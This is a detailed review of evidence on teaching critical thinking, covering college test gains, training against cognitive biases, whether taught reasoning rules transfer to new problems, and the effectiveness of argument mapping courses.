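The sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa reached a much gloomier conclusion about college in their 2011 book *Academically Adrift*. They tracked the scores of 2,362 students at 24 American institutions on the Collegiate Learning Assessment, as Truthout's *Undergrads May Fail Critical Thinking Test but Academia Is Failing Them* recounts. Scores rose by an average of only 0.18 standard deviations over the first two years of college. In one of the test's tasks, a company is about to buy a small plane when another of the same model crashes, and students read documents about the accident and write a memo advising the company what to do.

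The Christian Science Monitor's *How colleges can measure up in teaching ‘critical thinking’* repeats the claim that more than a third of students made no significant gains in four years. Lane explains in *A Central Conclusion in Academically Adrift is Faulty* that claims of this kind rest on a statistical mistake. To decide whether one student's gain was significant, Arum and Roksa used the standard error of the whole sample's average gain, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 2,362 students, it is about 49 times smaller than the standard deviation of the gains. Almost any rise therefore counted as significant, and the students with "no significant gain" were mostly those whose scores fell or stayed the same.

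If every student truly improved by 0.18 standard deviations on a test with a reliability of .87, measurement error alone would still make about 36% of them score lower the second time. The share of students without a significant gain is therefore a bad estimate of how many learned nothing. This problem does not affect the average gain of 0.18.

Other researchers have found much more growth with the same test. *Students Might Not Be 'Academically Adrift' After All, Study Finds* (2013) reports that two studies by the Council for Aid to Education, which created the test, found substantial gains. The council has an interest in showing that colleges can raise scores on its test. DeBoer's *Study of the Week* discusses a study in which average scores rose by more than 100 points on a scale from 400 to 1600. According to that study, different methods of estimating growth may explain the contrast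 with Arum and Roksa.

Results from a successor test, the CLA+, are closer to Arum and Roksa's. OECD's *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?* analyses data from six countries between 2016 and 2021. Entering students averaged 1,086 points and exiting students 1,097, which the OECD reports as an effect size of 0.10. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) quotes the report's more encouraging finding that 58% of entering students were in the two lowest levels, against 47% of exiting students. If scores are normally distributed, that implies an effect size nearer 0.28. The two may differ because the 0.10 figure weights each country equally, regardless of how many students it tested.

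Dropout also distorts comparisons between entering and exiting students. In the extreme case where the lowest-scoring quarter leave, the remaining students would average 0.42 standard deviations above the original group without having learned anything. Real dropout depends much less on test scores, but it probably still makes gains look larger than they are. Low motivation could make gains look smaller, because students have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't affect their grades, and final-year students may care even less than new ones.

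Arum and Roksa's result is also closer to Huber and Kuncel's when both are compared over four years. A gain of 0.18 in two years would be 0.36 in four if students kept up the same pace, while Huber and Kuncel's figure is 0.58. Both results are compatible with moderate growth, and neither shows how much of that growth college causes.

### Training against cognitive biases

Some teachers try to reduce cognitive biases instead of teaching critical thinking in general. These biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes (confirmation bias). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such training, with 10,941 students. The 41 studies that could be pooled showed an average effect of *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence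 interval 0.14 to 0.39).

Every trial was randomised, so self-selection is less of a worry here than in most of this literature, and the result is encouragingly close to the 0.30 from Abrami's randomised experiments. But Swaryandini's team judged every study to be at unclear or high risk of bias. Random assignment does not help much if, say, many students drop out of one group or the researchers measure several outcomes and report the best. The team also found some risk of publication bias. The true average could well be lower than 0.26.

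Some biases were hard to shift, including the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. For example, people may guess that a quiet woman who reads Latin poetry is a classics professor rather than a nurse, although there are vastly more nurses. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press statement about the review, reports that training on a range of biases helped most. This finding also compares different studies, so it has the same weakness as Abrami's figure for mentoring.

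Most of the trials measured whether students made fewer errors on the tasks the training targeted, which is near transfer at best. Swaryandini and colleagues doubt the evidence shows that students make better decisions outside the classroom.

### The quality of recent studies

Abrami's search ended in 2009. Schoute and Alexander's review, published in the *Review of Educational Research* in August 2025, covered 45 studies of undergraduates from 2010 to 2023. They planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because most of the studies reported neither effect sizes nor the statistics needed to calculate them. They also could not properly analyse the length of courses, since many researchers gave the number of weeks but not the hours.

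Of the 45 studies, 37 reported at least one positive effect, but only four were randomised experiments, and ten of the others lacked a comparison group, a pre-test or both. Fourteen studies aimed to improve students' skill but measured their dispositions or motivation. More than half relied entirely on students' self-reports. The choice of measure seems to matter, because courses appeared successful on 24 of 30 measures of students' own perceptions or dispositions (80%), but on only 11 of 17 tests that required them to demonstrate critical thinking (65%). The gap could be due to chance, since the numbers are small and the courses very different, but students who have just spent a term on critical thinking also have good reason to say that it worked.

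Some researchers also drew stronger conclusions than their data supported. Schoute and Alexander criticise a nursing study in which the researchers analysed eight separate scores from the California skills test without correcting for the number of comparisons. Two scores changed significantly between the start and end of the course, and the researchers concluded that the course had been effective.

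## Experiments on whether taught rules of reasoning carry over to new problems

Evaluations of whole courses rarely show why a gain did or did not carry over to new problems, because a course mixes many lessons. Experimenters can instead teach a single rule, often in under an hour, and choose how unfamiliar the test problems are and how long after the lesson to give them. People can often use a rule on new topics if they are tested immediately and know the rule is relevant. Otherwise, the results are less consistent and depend a lot on which rule was taught.

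### A solution people have just read

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave participants a puzzle about a doctor using rays to destroy a tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small units along several roads at once.

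Pedone (2001) gives typical results. About 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story and about 30% after reading about the general. When the experimenters then hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% solved it. So of every seven people who had missed the connection, about five could use the story once they knew it was relevant. Some of them may have benefited just from a second try, but that is unlikely to explain most of the jump, since so few people solve the puzzle unaided. (American Educator puts the success rate after a hint at nearly 100%, which is higher than the 80% or so that Pedone's figures imply.)

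Comparing two solved cases seems to make a solution easier to recognise later. In an experiment described in American Educator, business students read one story about companies with a shipping problem and another about two students planning a holiday. In both stories, the same kind of contract resolved a negotiation. Two weeks later, students who had compared the stories were more likely to use that kind of contract in a new problem than students who had only read them.

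Another method, from the psychologist Richard Catrambone, is to label each step of a solution with its purpose. Suppose one printer finishes a job in 6 hours and another in 3. To find how long they take together, students can learn to add 1/6 and 1/3 and flip the result, which gives 2 hours. If a quarter of the job is already done, students who only memorised the steps may get stuck. Those who know that the sum is the share of the job done per hour can divide the remaining 3/4 by 1/2 and get 1.5 hours.

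### The law of large numbers

According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it came from. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested ways of teaching this rule on 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey suburbs. They randomly assigned each small group of participants to a type of training, which lasted at most about 25 minutes, or to no training. Some groups read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples from everyday life, and others did both. The remaining trained groups got only a one-sentence definition with a brief example.

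Everyone then wrote answers to the same problems, 15 of which called for the rule. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A coder who did not know each person's training judged whether each answer used statistical ideas and, if so, whether it used them well. The last column below is the product of the two figures.

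| Training | Answers using statistics | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

People who got the full training gave twice as many good answers as people who got none, which is a large gain for 25 minutes. But trained people were also told in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, which put them in a similar position to Gick and Holyoak's participants after the hint. The hint alone can't explain the gain, because the group given the one-sentence definition got similar encouragement and did about as well as the untrained group. Still, the experiment shows that people can apply the rule when prompted, and is weaker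 evidence that they would think of it themselves.

The training helped about equally with problems where chance was obvious, such as lotteries; problems about measurable things, such as sports results; and problems about personal impressions, such as choosing a college after a single visit, even though all the worked examples had been about measurable things. In a second experiment, with 166 University of Michigan students, Fong and colleagues trained three groups, each with examples of a different kind of problem. Untrained students used statistics in 53% of answers, and the trained groups did so in 72% to 81%. No group did especially well on the kind of problem it had practised.

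This is hard to reconcile with the view that people learn only separate skills for separate subjects. But Fong and colleagues warned against generalising too far, because their three kinds of problem were very broad and the test came immediately after the training. They thought training on something narrower, such as sports alone, might have carried over less well.

### The selection task and courses in logic

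Logic seems at least as general as statistics, but it has been much harder to teach. Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other.

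Only an A paired with a number other than 4 would break the rule. The A needs checking because the number on its back might not be 4, and the 7 because it might have an A on its back. The B is irrelevant, and so is the 4, because the rule allows other letters to be paired with a 4. Most people choose the A but leave out the 7. Wason and Shapiro found that students mostly failed to pick the equivalent of the 7, and that some also picked the equivalent of the 4.

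The same people do well if the rule concerns permission. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the four cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Cheng and Holyoak's *On the natural selection of reasoning theories* (1989) attributes this to "pragmatic reasoning schemas", general rules about matters such as permission and obligation that people learn from experience. A permission schema applies to drinking, driving and building permits, but not to letters and numbers on cards.

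Patricia Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues tested ways of teaching deductive reasoning in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning* (1986). They gave 53 students selection problems before and after an introductory logic course with about 40 hours of classes. Errors fell by only about 3 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, a short lesson on how obligations work did improve performance. Abstract training in logic also helped when combined with worked examples of selection problems, but not on its own.

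The selection task may be a poor measure of what a logic course teaches. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016) note that other researchers have criticised the task used in an earlier study of this kind, and they gave students on a formal logic course a more sophisticated test of abstract reasoning with "if". Students who had studied some logic before improved significantly, and beginners did not. Perhaps students need more than one course to improve. But students who choose to take more logic may also be better at it to begin with, and finding a significant gain in only one group does not prove that the two groups' gains differed.

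Nisbett, in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, reports that a formal logic course did not help undergraduates with everyday problems involving "if" either, so the difficulty is not limited to the card task. Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Reasoners Succeed in the Wason Selection Task*, found that training on the task itself could steer people away from the tempting wrong answer without necessarily leading them to the right one.

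A logic course might still help with ordinary university work. *Who Benefits From a Foundational Logic Course?* (Quintana and Schunn, 2019) followed almost 15,000 undergraduates who began in science, technology and health fields. It compared the change in students' grades after they took introductory logic with the change in other students' grades over the same period. Grades rose after the course, especially for students who had started with low ones. This method removes fixed differences between students, but students may have taken logic just as they were starting to work harder, and grades reflect much besides reasoning.

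### Weeks later, without a reminder

Fong and colleagues tested 193 men from a large introductory statistics course without telling them it was a test. They phoned half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were surveying students' opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following year. A good answer is that such an outstanding season takes luck as well as skill, and the luck is unlikely to repeat.

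In the first week, 16% of students gave some kind of statistical explanation, and in the last week 37% did. The share who gave a *good* one rose from about 2% to about 14%. Answers to a question about early-season batting averages improved similarly, but answers to two other questions did not improve, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. The survey also had no comparison group of students who weren't taking statistics, and some weak students may have left the course by the last week. Even so, this is better evidence of unprompted transfer than the laboratory results, because nothing in the call pointed to the course.

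Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett studied the effect of delay again in 1991. They taught the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, and tested people on both topics, some immediately and some after two weeks. In the immediate test, the topic of the examples made little difference. After two weeks, people did better on the topic they had practised, though they still did better than untrained people on the other. So the training in the 1986 experiments probably carried over to new topics as well as it did partly because people were tested soon after the lesson.

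Nisbett describes similar results for cost-benefit rules, such as the rule that money already spent should not affect a decision. Someone who has paid for a concert ticket but feels ill, for example, should consider only whether they would enjoy the evening, because the money is gone either way. College students learned such rules in sessions of under an hour. Two weeks later, researchers phoned them, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked quite different from the training examples. The trained students used the rules more than untrained students did.

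Undergraduates who had taken an economics course, however, were no more likely to use these rules than those who had not. Nobody directly compared the course with the short session, but the contrast suggests that everyday examples of a rule may matter more than hours spent on the subject. Nisbett adds that academics who use the rules more have higher salaries, and that students who use them more tend to get better grades than their admission test scores predict. These are only correlations, and conscientious people may be more likely both to use the rules and to earn higher salaries or grades.

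### Practice and explaining one's answers

Anita Heijltjes and colleagues in the Netherlands ran experiments on teaching economics students to avoid biased reasoning. They found that explicit instruction worked best when students also practised, but the benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of task they had been taught. Asking students to explain their answers to themselves during practice did not reliably increase the benefit.

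Lara van Peppen, Heijltjes and colleagues studied self-explanation again in *Effects of Self-Explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills* (2018). They taught 79 first-year students two kinds of reasoning task and tested them on four, immediately and two weeks later. Scores rose on both practised and unpractised tasks, and the gains lasted. But every student had received the instruction, so part of the rise may have come from taking similar tests again. Students who had to explain their answers did no better on the unpractised tasks and did worse on some of the practised ones.

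If students fail to transfer a rule because they don't notice that it applies, a reminder should help. Van Peppen's group later tested this in two experiments with about 300 students in total, helping some of them recognise or recall what they had learned. The help made no significant difference, whereas a hint worked very well in the fortress experiments. One possible reason is that the general's plan is easy to apply once it comes to mind, while a student who remembers that base rates matter still has to work out how to combine them with the other evidence.

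### A planning tutor tested on a different task

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured how the benefit of training shrinks as the test becomes less like the training. In their computer game, players move a spider through a web and collect the reward or loss hidden at each stop. They can pay a dollar to reveal any of these amounts before setting off. The amounts are at most 4 at the first stop but can reach 48 at the last, so a good player looks at the final stops first and works backwards.

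The tutor gave feedback on how players planned rather than on the route they took. When players chose a poor place to look, they had to wait, and the tutor showed them a better choice. People who had practised with the tutor for ten rounds averaged 94 on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100. Those who had practised without feedback averaged 77. Telling people only which way they should have moved did not help.

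A day later, a new group of people did a harder task, planning flights with five steps instead of three and with different amounts at stake. Those who had used the tutor scored 81, against 58 for those who had practised without feedback, an effect size of 0.69. This is impressive, but looking at the end first was still the right approach, and flights through a network of airports look a lot like paths through a web.

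In a test of far transfer, 963 people planned a cheap road trip by looking up hotel prices by city in a search engine. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, and only the hotels in those cities varied much in price, so checking the final stops first was again a good strategy. The tutored group scored 52 and the group without feedback 44, an effect size of only 0.18. The p-value was .023 on a one-sided test, so the result would be only just significant on an ordinary two-sided test. The tutored group did not do significantly better than people who had received feedback on their moves.

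The effect was this small even though participants had a lot of help in applying the lesson. The road trip followed directly after the training, and beforehand the researchers asked everyone to describe how the lesson of the game could help in planning a road trip. Nearly all the tutored players had learned to look at the end first, but they did so on only 46% of the road trips, compared with 39% for players who had practised without feedback. Callaway and colleagues think an effect of 0.18 is probably the most one could expect in real life.

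### Bias training and forecasting

In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about several cognitive biases. The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% two or three months later, and generally did better than the video. The tests covered the same biases as the training, as did most trials behind the pooled estimate of 0.26 for bias training, so neither result provides much evidence about decisions elsewhere.

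In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge gave the game to 290 graduate students on three professional programmes. As part of their studies, the students also worked through a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after managers approved the launch in unusually cold weather. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option, which was the one that looking for confirming evidence would lead them towards.

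This is some of the best evidence that training can affect a decision when nobody mentions the training. But it comes from one decision per student in a single case. Timetabling, rather than random assignment, determined whether students played the game before or after the case, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In forecasting, events supply the score, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as good reasoning. Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016). Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and conflicts, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour. It covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. The researchers then calculated a Brier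 score for each forecast:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election scores 0.18 if the candidate wins and 0.98 if the candidate loses, while a 50% forecast scores 0.50 either way.

Trained forecasters had scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones across the four years. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.40, for example, trained ones would average between about 0.36 and 0.38, where lower is better. The improvement is small but valuable for an hour of training, and it held up on questions written after the training. The result shows that the advice works across many political topics. But the forecasters knew they had been trained for exactly this task, so it leaves open whether people would use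 the advice when nobody has asked them for a probability.

### Which rules carry over

Rules about samples, chance and costs have carried over to new topics fairly well, but the formal logic of "if" has not. Nisbett argues that people already have rough, intuitive versions of the statistical rules, so teaching only has to improve them. He considers much of formal logic artificial, with no such intuitions to build on. The success of lessons about obligation fits this explanation. So does *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, in which Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects. Fong and colleagues also chose problems that some untrained people already answered statistically, and cautioned that brief training might not help with other problems.

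Differences between the tests may explain part of the contrast. In the 1986 experiments, someone could get credit for a statistical answer by mentioning luck or sample size, while the selection task has only one correct answer. A fairer comparison would teach both kinds of rule for the same length of time and grade written explanations of both. Until someone does that, Nisbett's explanation is plausible but not well tested.

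The most promising way to teach a rule of reasoning is to state it explicitly, give varied worked examples, and then set exercises with feedback on how the learner reached an answer. Fong and colleagues found that the explanation and the examples each added about as much when combined as they did alone. Self-explanation looks less useful than its popularity among teachers suggests, at least for short training against bias.

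People also have to learn when not to use a rule. Fong and colleagues included seven problems with samples that were already large enough, or that were large but biased. Trained people rarely made the mistake of calling these samples too small, but on three of the problems they did so about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for untrained people. Callaway's team found that people kept using the strategy they had learned from the tutor in a new setting where it was not especially effective. The team thinks researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors for real decisions.

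## Argument mapping courses compared with other teaching

An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims in an argument support or oppose which others. In some critical thinking courses, students spend most of a term drawing them. These courses have produced some of the largest gains on critical thinking tests, and supporters say mapping is about twice as effective as other methods. The gains are probably real, but few studies have compared mapping with equally demanding teaching, so it is unclear how much the maps themselves contribute.

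### Mapping one argument

Suppose a student has to map this passage:

> Nobody deserves praise for their talents, because nobody chooses them. Admittedly, talents come partly from practice, and people choose whether to practise. But whether people practise depends on their temperament, which they do not choose.

Each map has one main conclusion, and each box holds one claim, written as a full sentence. The student first finds the conclusion, "Nobody deserves praise for their talents", and puts it in a box at the top. The stated reason, "Nobody chooses their talents", goes in a box underneath.

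That reason does not support the conclusion by itself. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) explains two rules for finding the missing premise, both from Neil Thomason, a philosopher of science at the University of Melbourne. The Rabbit Rule is that every meaningful term in the conclusion must appear in each reason, because nobody can reach a conclusion about rabbits from premises that never mention rabbits. "Deserves praise" is in the conclusion but not in the reason, so the missing premise must contain it. The Holding Hands rule is that every meaningful term in a premise must appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. "Chooses" has appeared only once, so the missing premise must contain that too. The student can now write the missing premise, "Nobody deserves praise for anything they did not choose." Brackets around it show that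 the author left it unstated.

The two premises support the conclusion only together, so they go side by side under a single line. If the student drew them as separate reasons, the map would imply that either could support the conclusion alone. Twardy found this to be the most common mistake, even among very bright students. A separate reason, such as that praise makes talented people lazy, would get its own line and need its own unstated premise.

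An objection goes under the particular claim it attacks, follows the same rules, and can have objections of its own. Written as an indented list, the finished map looks like this:

- Nobody deserves praise for their talents.
  - *Because:* Nobody chooses their talents. + [Nobody deserves praise for anything they did not choose.]
    - *Objection to "Nobody chooses their talents":* Talents come partly from practice. + People choose whether to practise.
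      - *Reply to "People choose whether to practise":* Whether people practise depends on their temperament, which they did not choose. + [Nobody chooses anything that depends on something they did not choose.]

The rules only require the words to match up, so a map can follow them and still contain a bad argument. The student has to judge the premises separately, but the map makes it easier to see which ones to question. For example, the last premise in brackets was unstated in the original passage, and it would rule out almost every choice anyone makes.

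Twardy's students all knew the Rabbit Rule by heart from his course, but for the first half of the term they usually failed to apply it to their own argument maps. He thinks they filled in the missing premises in their heads without noticing.

### Why mapping might help

One proposed explanation is that maps reduce the load on memory. Someone reading prose has to remember the claims while working out how they connect, but a map keeps both the claims and the connections in view.

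The other is deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for the kind of training he found behind elite performance in fields such as music and sport. Learners repeat exercises that target a particular part of their performance, move on to harder ones after mastering these, and get feedback from a coach. Doing an activity a lot is not enough, which is why a social tennis player can play for years without improving. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, suggest that the same is true of most academics, who argue all the time but seldom do exercises to get better at it. On this view, maps are useful largely because they make feedback quick. A student can compare a map with a model answer, and a tutor can write "RR" next to a violation of the Rabbit Rule.

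Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving two groups the same exercises, hours and feedback, with one group drawing maps and the other working in prose. If maps help by reducing how much students must hold in memory, the mapping group should learn more, especially from long arguments. If the gains come from practice and feedback, the two groups should do about equally well, and both should improve with more hours.

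Easing the load on memory also can't fully explain the higher test scores, since students take the tests without mapping software. They must have learned something that stays with them. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) suggests that they may have learned mental templates for how arguments fit together.

### The Melbourne courses

Van Gelder's team built a one-semester course at the University of Melbourne around argument-mapping exercises and their own software, Reason!Able. In 2002 and 2003, 232 first-year students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course. Their average score rose from 18.82 to 22.40 out of 34, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of 4.46 among American college students.

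This figure is the students' gain from the start of the course to the end, and there was no comparison group. Van Gelder and colleagues estimated from other studies that students would have gained about 0.3 anyway, which leaves 0.5 as the effect of the course. But one of those studies followed students who were taking a course in writing and critical thinking, so 0.3 may be too high for students who take no such course. Using a later pooled estimate of 0.11 instead would leave about 0.7.

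Motivation may account for some of the gain. The team counted the higher of the two scores for 5% of the grade so that students would try equally hard on both tests. But students who know they have a second chance still have less reason to try hard on the first test.

The software recorded every mouse click, so the team could check whether students who practised more also improved more. Students with valid records averaged about 10 hours on the software, and the correlation between hours and gains was 0.31. That corresponds to roughly 1.8 more correct answers per ten extra hours, or about half the average gain. This fits the practice theory, but students chose how much to practise, and keener students may have both practised more and learned more from the lectures.

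Philosophers at Monash University accepted a challenge to compare their students' gains with Melbourne's, and their students gained much less. Twardy, a researcher at Monash, suspected that much of Melbourne's success came from van Gelder's enthusiasm. He then took over the Melbourne lectures, although he had little teaching experience and by his own account taught the first half poorly. His class of about 135 gained 0.72. So the method doesn't depend on having its inventor as the lecturer, though van Gelder still taught two of the nine tutorial groups and had developed the materials.

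### Different teaching in the same course

*Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) compared teaching methods in a Monash course that stayed largely the same while the method changed each semester. In the first version, 43 students built maps by selecting sentences from a passage, and a program marked every step with a green tick or a red cross. They gained 0.45 on the California test, compared with 0.19 for students in a version without special exercises and 0.22 for students in a version that used Reason!Able without automated feedback.

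The groups were too small to show whether the feedback helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 0.45 and 0.19 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Another version used no mapping and did nearly as well, with a gain of 0.40. It used peer instruction, in which the lecturer would stop to ask a multiple-choice question and, if the answers were mixed, students tried to persuade their neighbours and then voted again.

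Van Gelder says that disappointing replications used argument maps but cut the practice, which he considers the most important ingredient. He predicts negligible results without lots of it. The Monash students who got automated feedback did spend only 5 to 7 hours on mapping exercises, compared with about 10 in Melbourne. Van Gelder pooled 26 studies of mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses.

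This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the case for maps in particular. If practice matters most, a fair test of mapping needs a comparison course with just as much practice on arguments in prose. Van Gelder's intensive courses also had teachers who were highly skilled at mapping, so his comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of good teachers.

In 2011 and 2012, the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project combined argument mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of dramatic gains. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, reports that the results were mixed and hard to interpret. She concludes that mapping probably works as an aid to good teaching.

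The size of the measured effect also depends on the test. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which mapping students took both the California test and logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. Nobody knows why, but the two forms of the California test share some identical or barely altered questions, so students may do better the second time partly because they remember them. That would inflate the gains in all the Melbourne and Monash courses.

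### The Princeton seminar

The study by Cullen and colleagues is the most informative one on mapping because it used LSAT questions and had a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 Princeton freshmen took a 12-week seminar in classes of fifteen. In each three-hour session, they worked in groups of two or three to map passages from real philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors moved between the groups to help. The instructors rarely explained the readings.

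Students also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. For the first four weeks they filled in blanks in partly finished maps, then built maps from scratch. They revised their drafts in response to comments and received individual written feedback on the final versions, but no grades. Altogether this came to about 100 hours of closely supervised practice.

The comparison group was 56 freshmen who took other courses. Both groups answered one set of LSAT questions at the start of the semester and another at the end, and the researchers randomised which set came first. The seminar students' scores rose by 2.6 questions and the comparison group's by 0.48, so the gain that the seminar might explain is:

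$$2.6 - 0.48 = 2.12 \text{ questions}$$

Cullen and colleagues report this as an effect size of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). To get 0.71, one has to divide by about 2.9, the standard deviation of the students' *gains*. Dividing by 4.1, the standard deviation of their scores at the start, gives an effect size in the same units as most others in this literature:

$$\frac{2.12}{4.1} \approx 0.52$$

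The comparison group also started 1.5 questions ahead, and students with lower starting scores generally improved more. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 standard deviations. An effect between 0.37 and 0.52 is still good, particularly on a reliable test that looks quite different from the seminar's exercises. But it is much closer to the 0.30 average for critical thinking courses in general than 0.71 is, and it took a lot of teaching to achieve.

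Self-selection could explain part of the advantage. Students had to apply for the seminar, and the university did not allow random assignment. The researchers mainly recruited comparison students who had been interested in the seminar but had not got a place, which is much better than using whoever was available. The two groups reported similar admission test scores and planned similar majors. Still, the seminar students may have tried harder on the final test, because they had just spent a semester on the skill it measured, while most of the comparison students were taking it because they were paid $20.

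The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by students in a large introductory philosophy lecture course. For one unit, both groups had the same readings and wrote on the same topics. A grader who knew neither the hypothesis nor who had written each essay scored the 15 seminar essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course on nine-point scales. Seminar essays averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the lecture course essays, and also scored higher for structure and accuracy. The overall effect size was 0.87, with a wide confidence interval of 0.26 to 1.48.

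This is encouraging because students had to write about an argument in their own words. But nobody compared the two groups' essays from before the course, so the seminar students may have been better writers to begin with. They also worked in a class of fifteen and got individual feedback every week.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison shows what the maps added. The comparison students got no intensive training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams. The researchers said they were running laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of the diagrams by teaching some people with maps and others with matching prose.

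### Mapping against outlining

Psychologists in Galway, Ireland, compared argument mapping with outlining, a similar method that uses no diagrams. An outline arranges claims in a hierarchy of indented lines, like the list above about talent and praise. In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011) allocated 81 psychology students to a course taught with maps, a course taught with outlines, or no course.

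In *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, Dwyer (2011) found that students who took a six-week course in either argument mapping or outlining did better on inductive reasoning than students who took no course. The two taught groups combined also did better on analysis and evaluation. Outlining therefore did about as well as mapping, but the study was too small to show that they are equally good. With about 27 students in each group, chance could hide a difference of half a standard deviation. The results are also subscores of the California test, and those subscores are not very reliable.

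*An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) describes a later trial that allocated 74 students to an eight-week online mapping course or to no instruction. The mapping group did better on the Halpern test overall, and on its sections for argument analysis and verbal reasoning. This is evidence that an online mapping course can raise scores on a test that includes written answers. The trial can't show whether mapping was responsible, though, because it didn't include another course for comparison.

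Dwyer also ran four experiments on memory. People who studied a map remembered more of an argument immediately afterwards than people who studied it as text. People who made their own map or outline remembered more than people who wrote a summary. This supports the idea that maps reduce the load on memory, but outlines seem to do so too. Perhaps the benefit comes mostly from sorting the claims into levels, not from the boxes and arrows.

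### Is mapping twice as effective?

Several sources claim that mapping is twice as effective as other teaching. In *Argumentation.io*, a post introducing his own mapping app, Surovell compares an effect of about 0.7 for mapping courses with 0.38 for courses that mix philosophy and critical thinking. The chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* says intensive mapping has more than twice the typical effect, citing van Gelder's pooled figures.

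Álvarez Ortiz (2007) made an early version of the comparison in her master's thesis, *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, which van Gelder supervised. She combined studies his team had collected with others she found, and concluded that students improve more in critical thinking courses than in philosophy courses, and much more with intensive mapping. Butchart and colleagues report that van Gelder drew on her work to estimate a gain of about 0.1 in a semester of ordinary university study and 0.3 in a typical critical thinking course. Students in his own courses had gained 0.8.

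These figures don't all measure the same thing:

| Courses | Test | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, van Gelder and colleagues | California | 0.80 | Gain score |
| Melbourne, Twardy | California | 0.72 | Gain score |
| Monash, mapping with automated feedback, Butchart and colleagues | California | 0.45 | Gain score |
| 26 mapping studies, van Gelder | Various | 0.7 | Pooled gain score |
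| Princeton, Cullen and colleagues | LSAT questions | 0.71 (0.52 if divided by the spread of scores) | Gain beyond the comparison group's |
| Critical thinking courses in general, Abrami's 2015 meta-analysis | Various | 0.30 | Advantage over a comparison group |

Van Gelder compared his 0.7 with Abrami's earlier average of 0.34 without subtracting what students would have gained anyway. The claim may still hold after this correction. If untaught students gain 0.11 in a semester, mapping courses add about 0.6, which is still twice 0.30. If they gain 0.3, as van Gelder's team assumed in 2004, mapping courses add 0.4 and most of their lead disappears.

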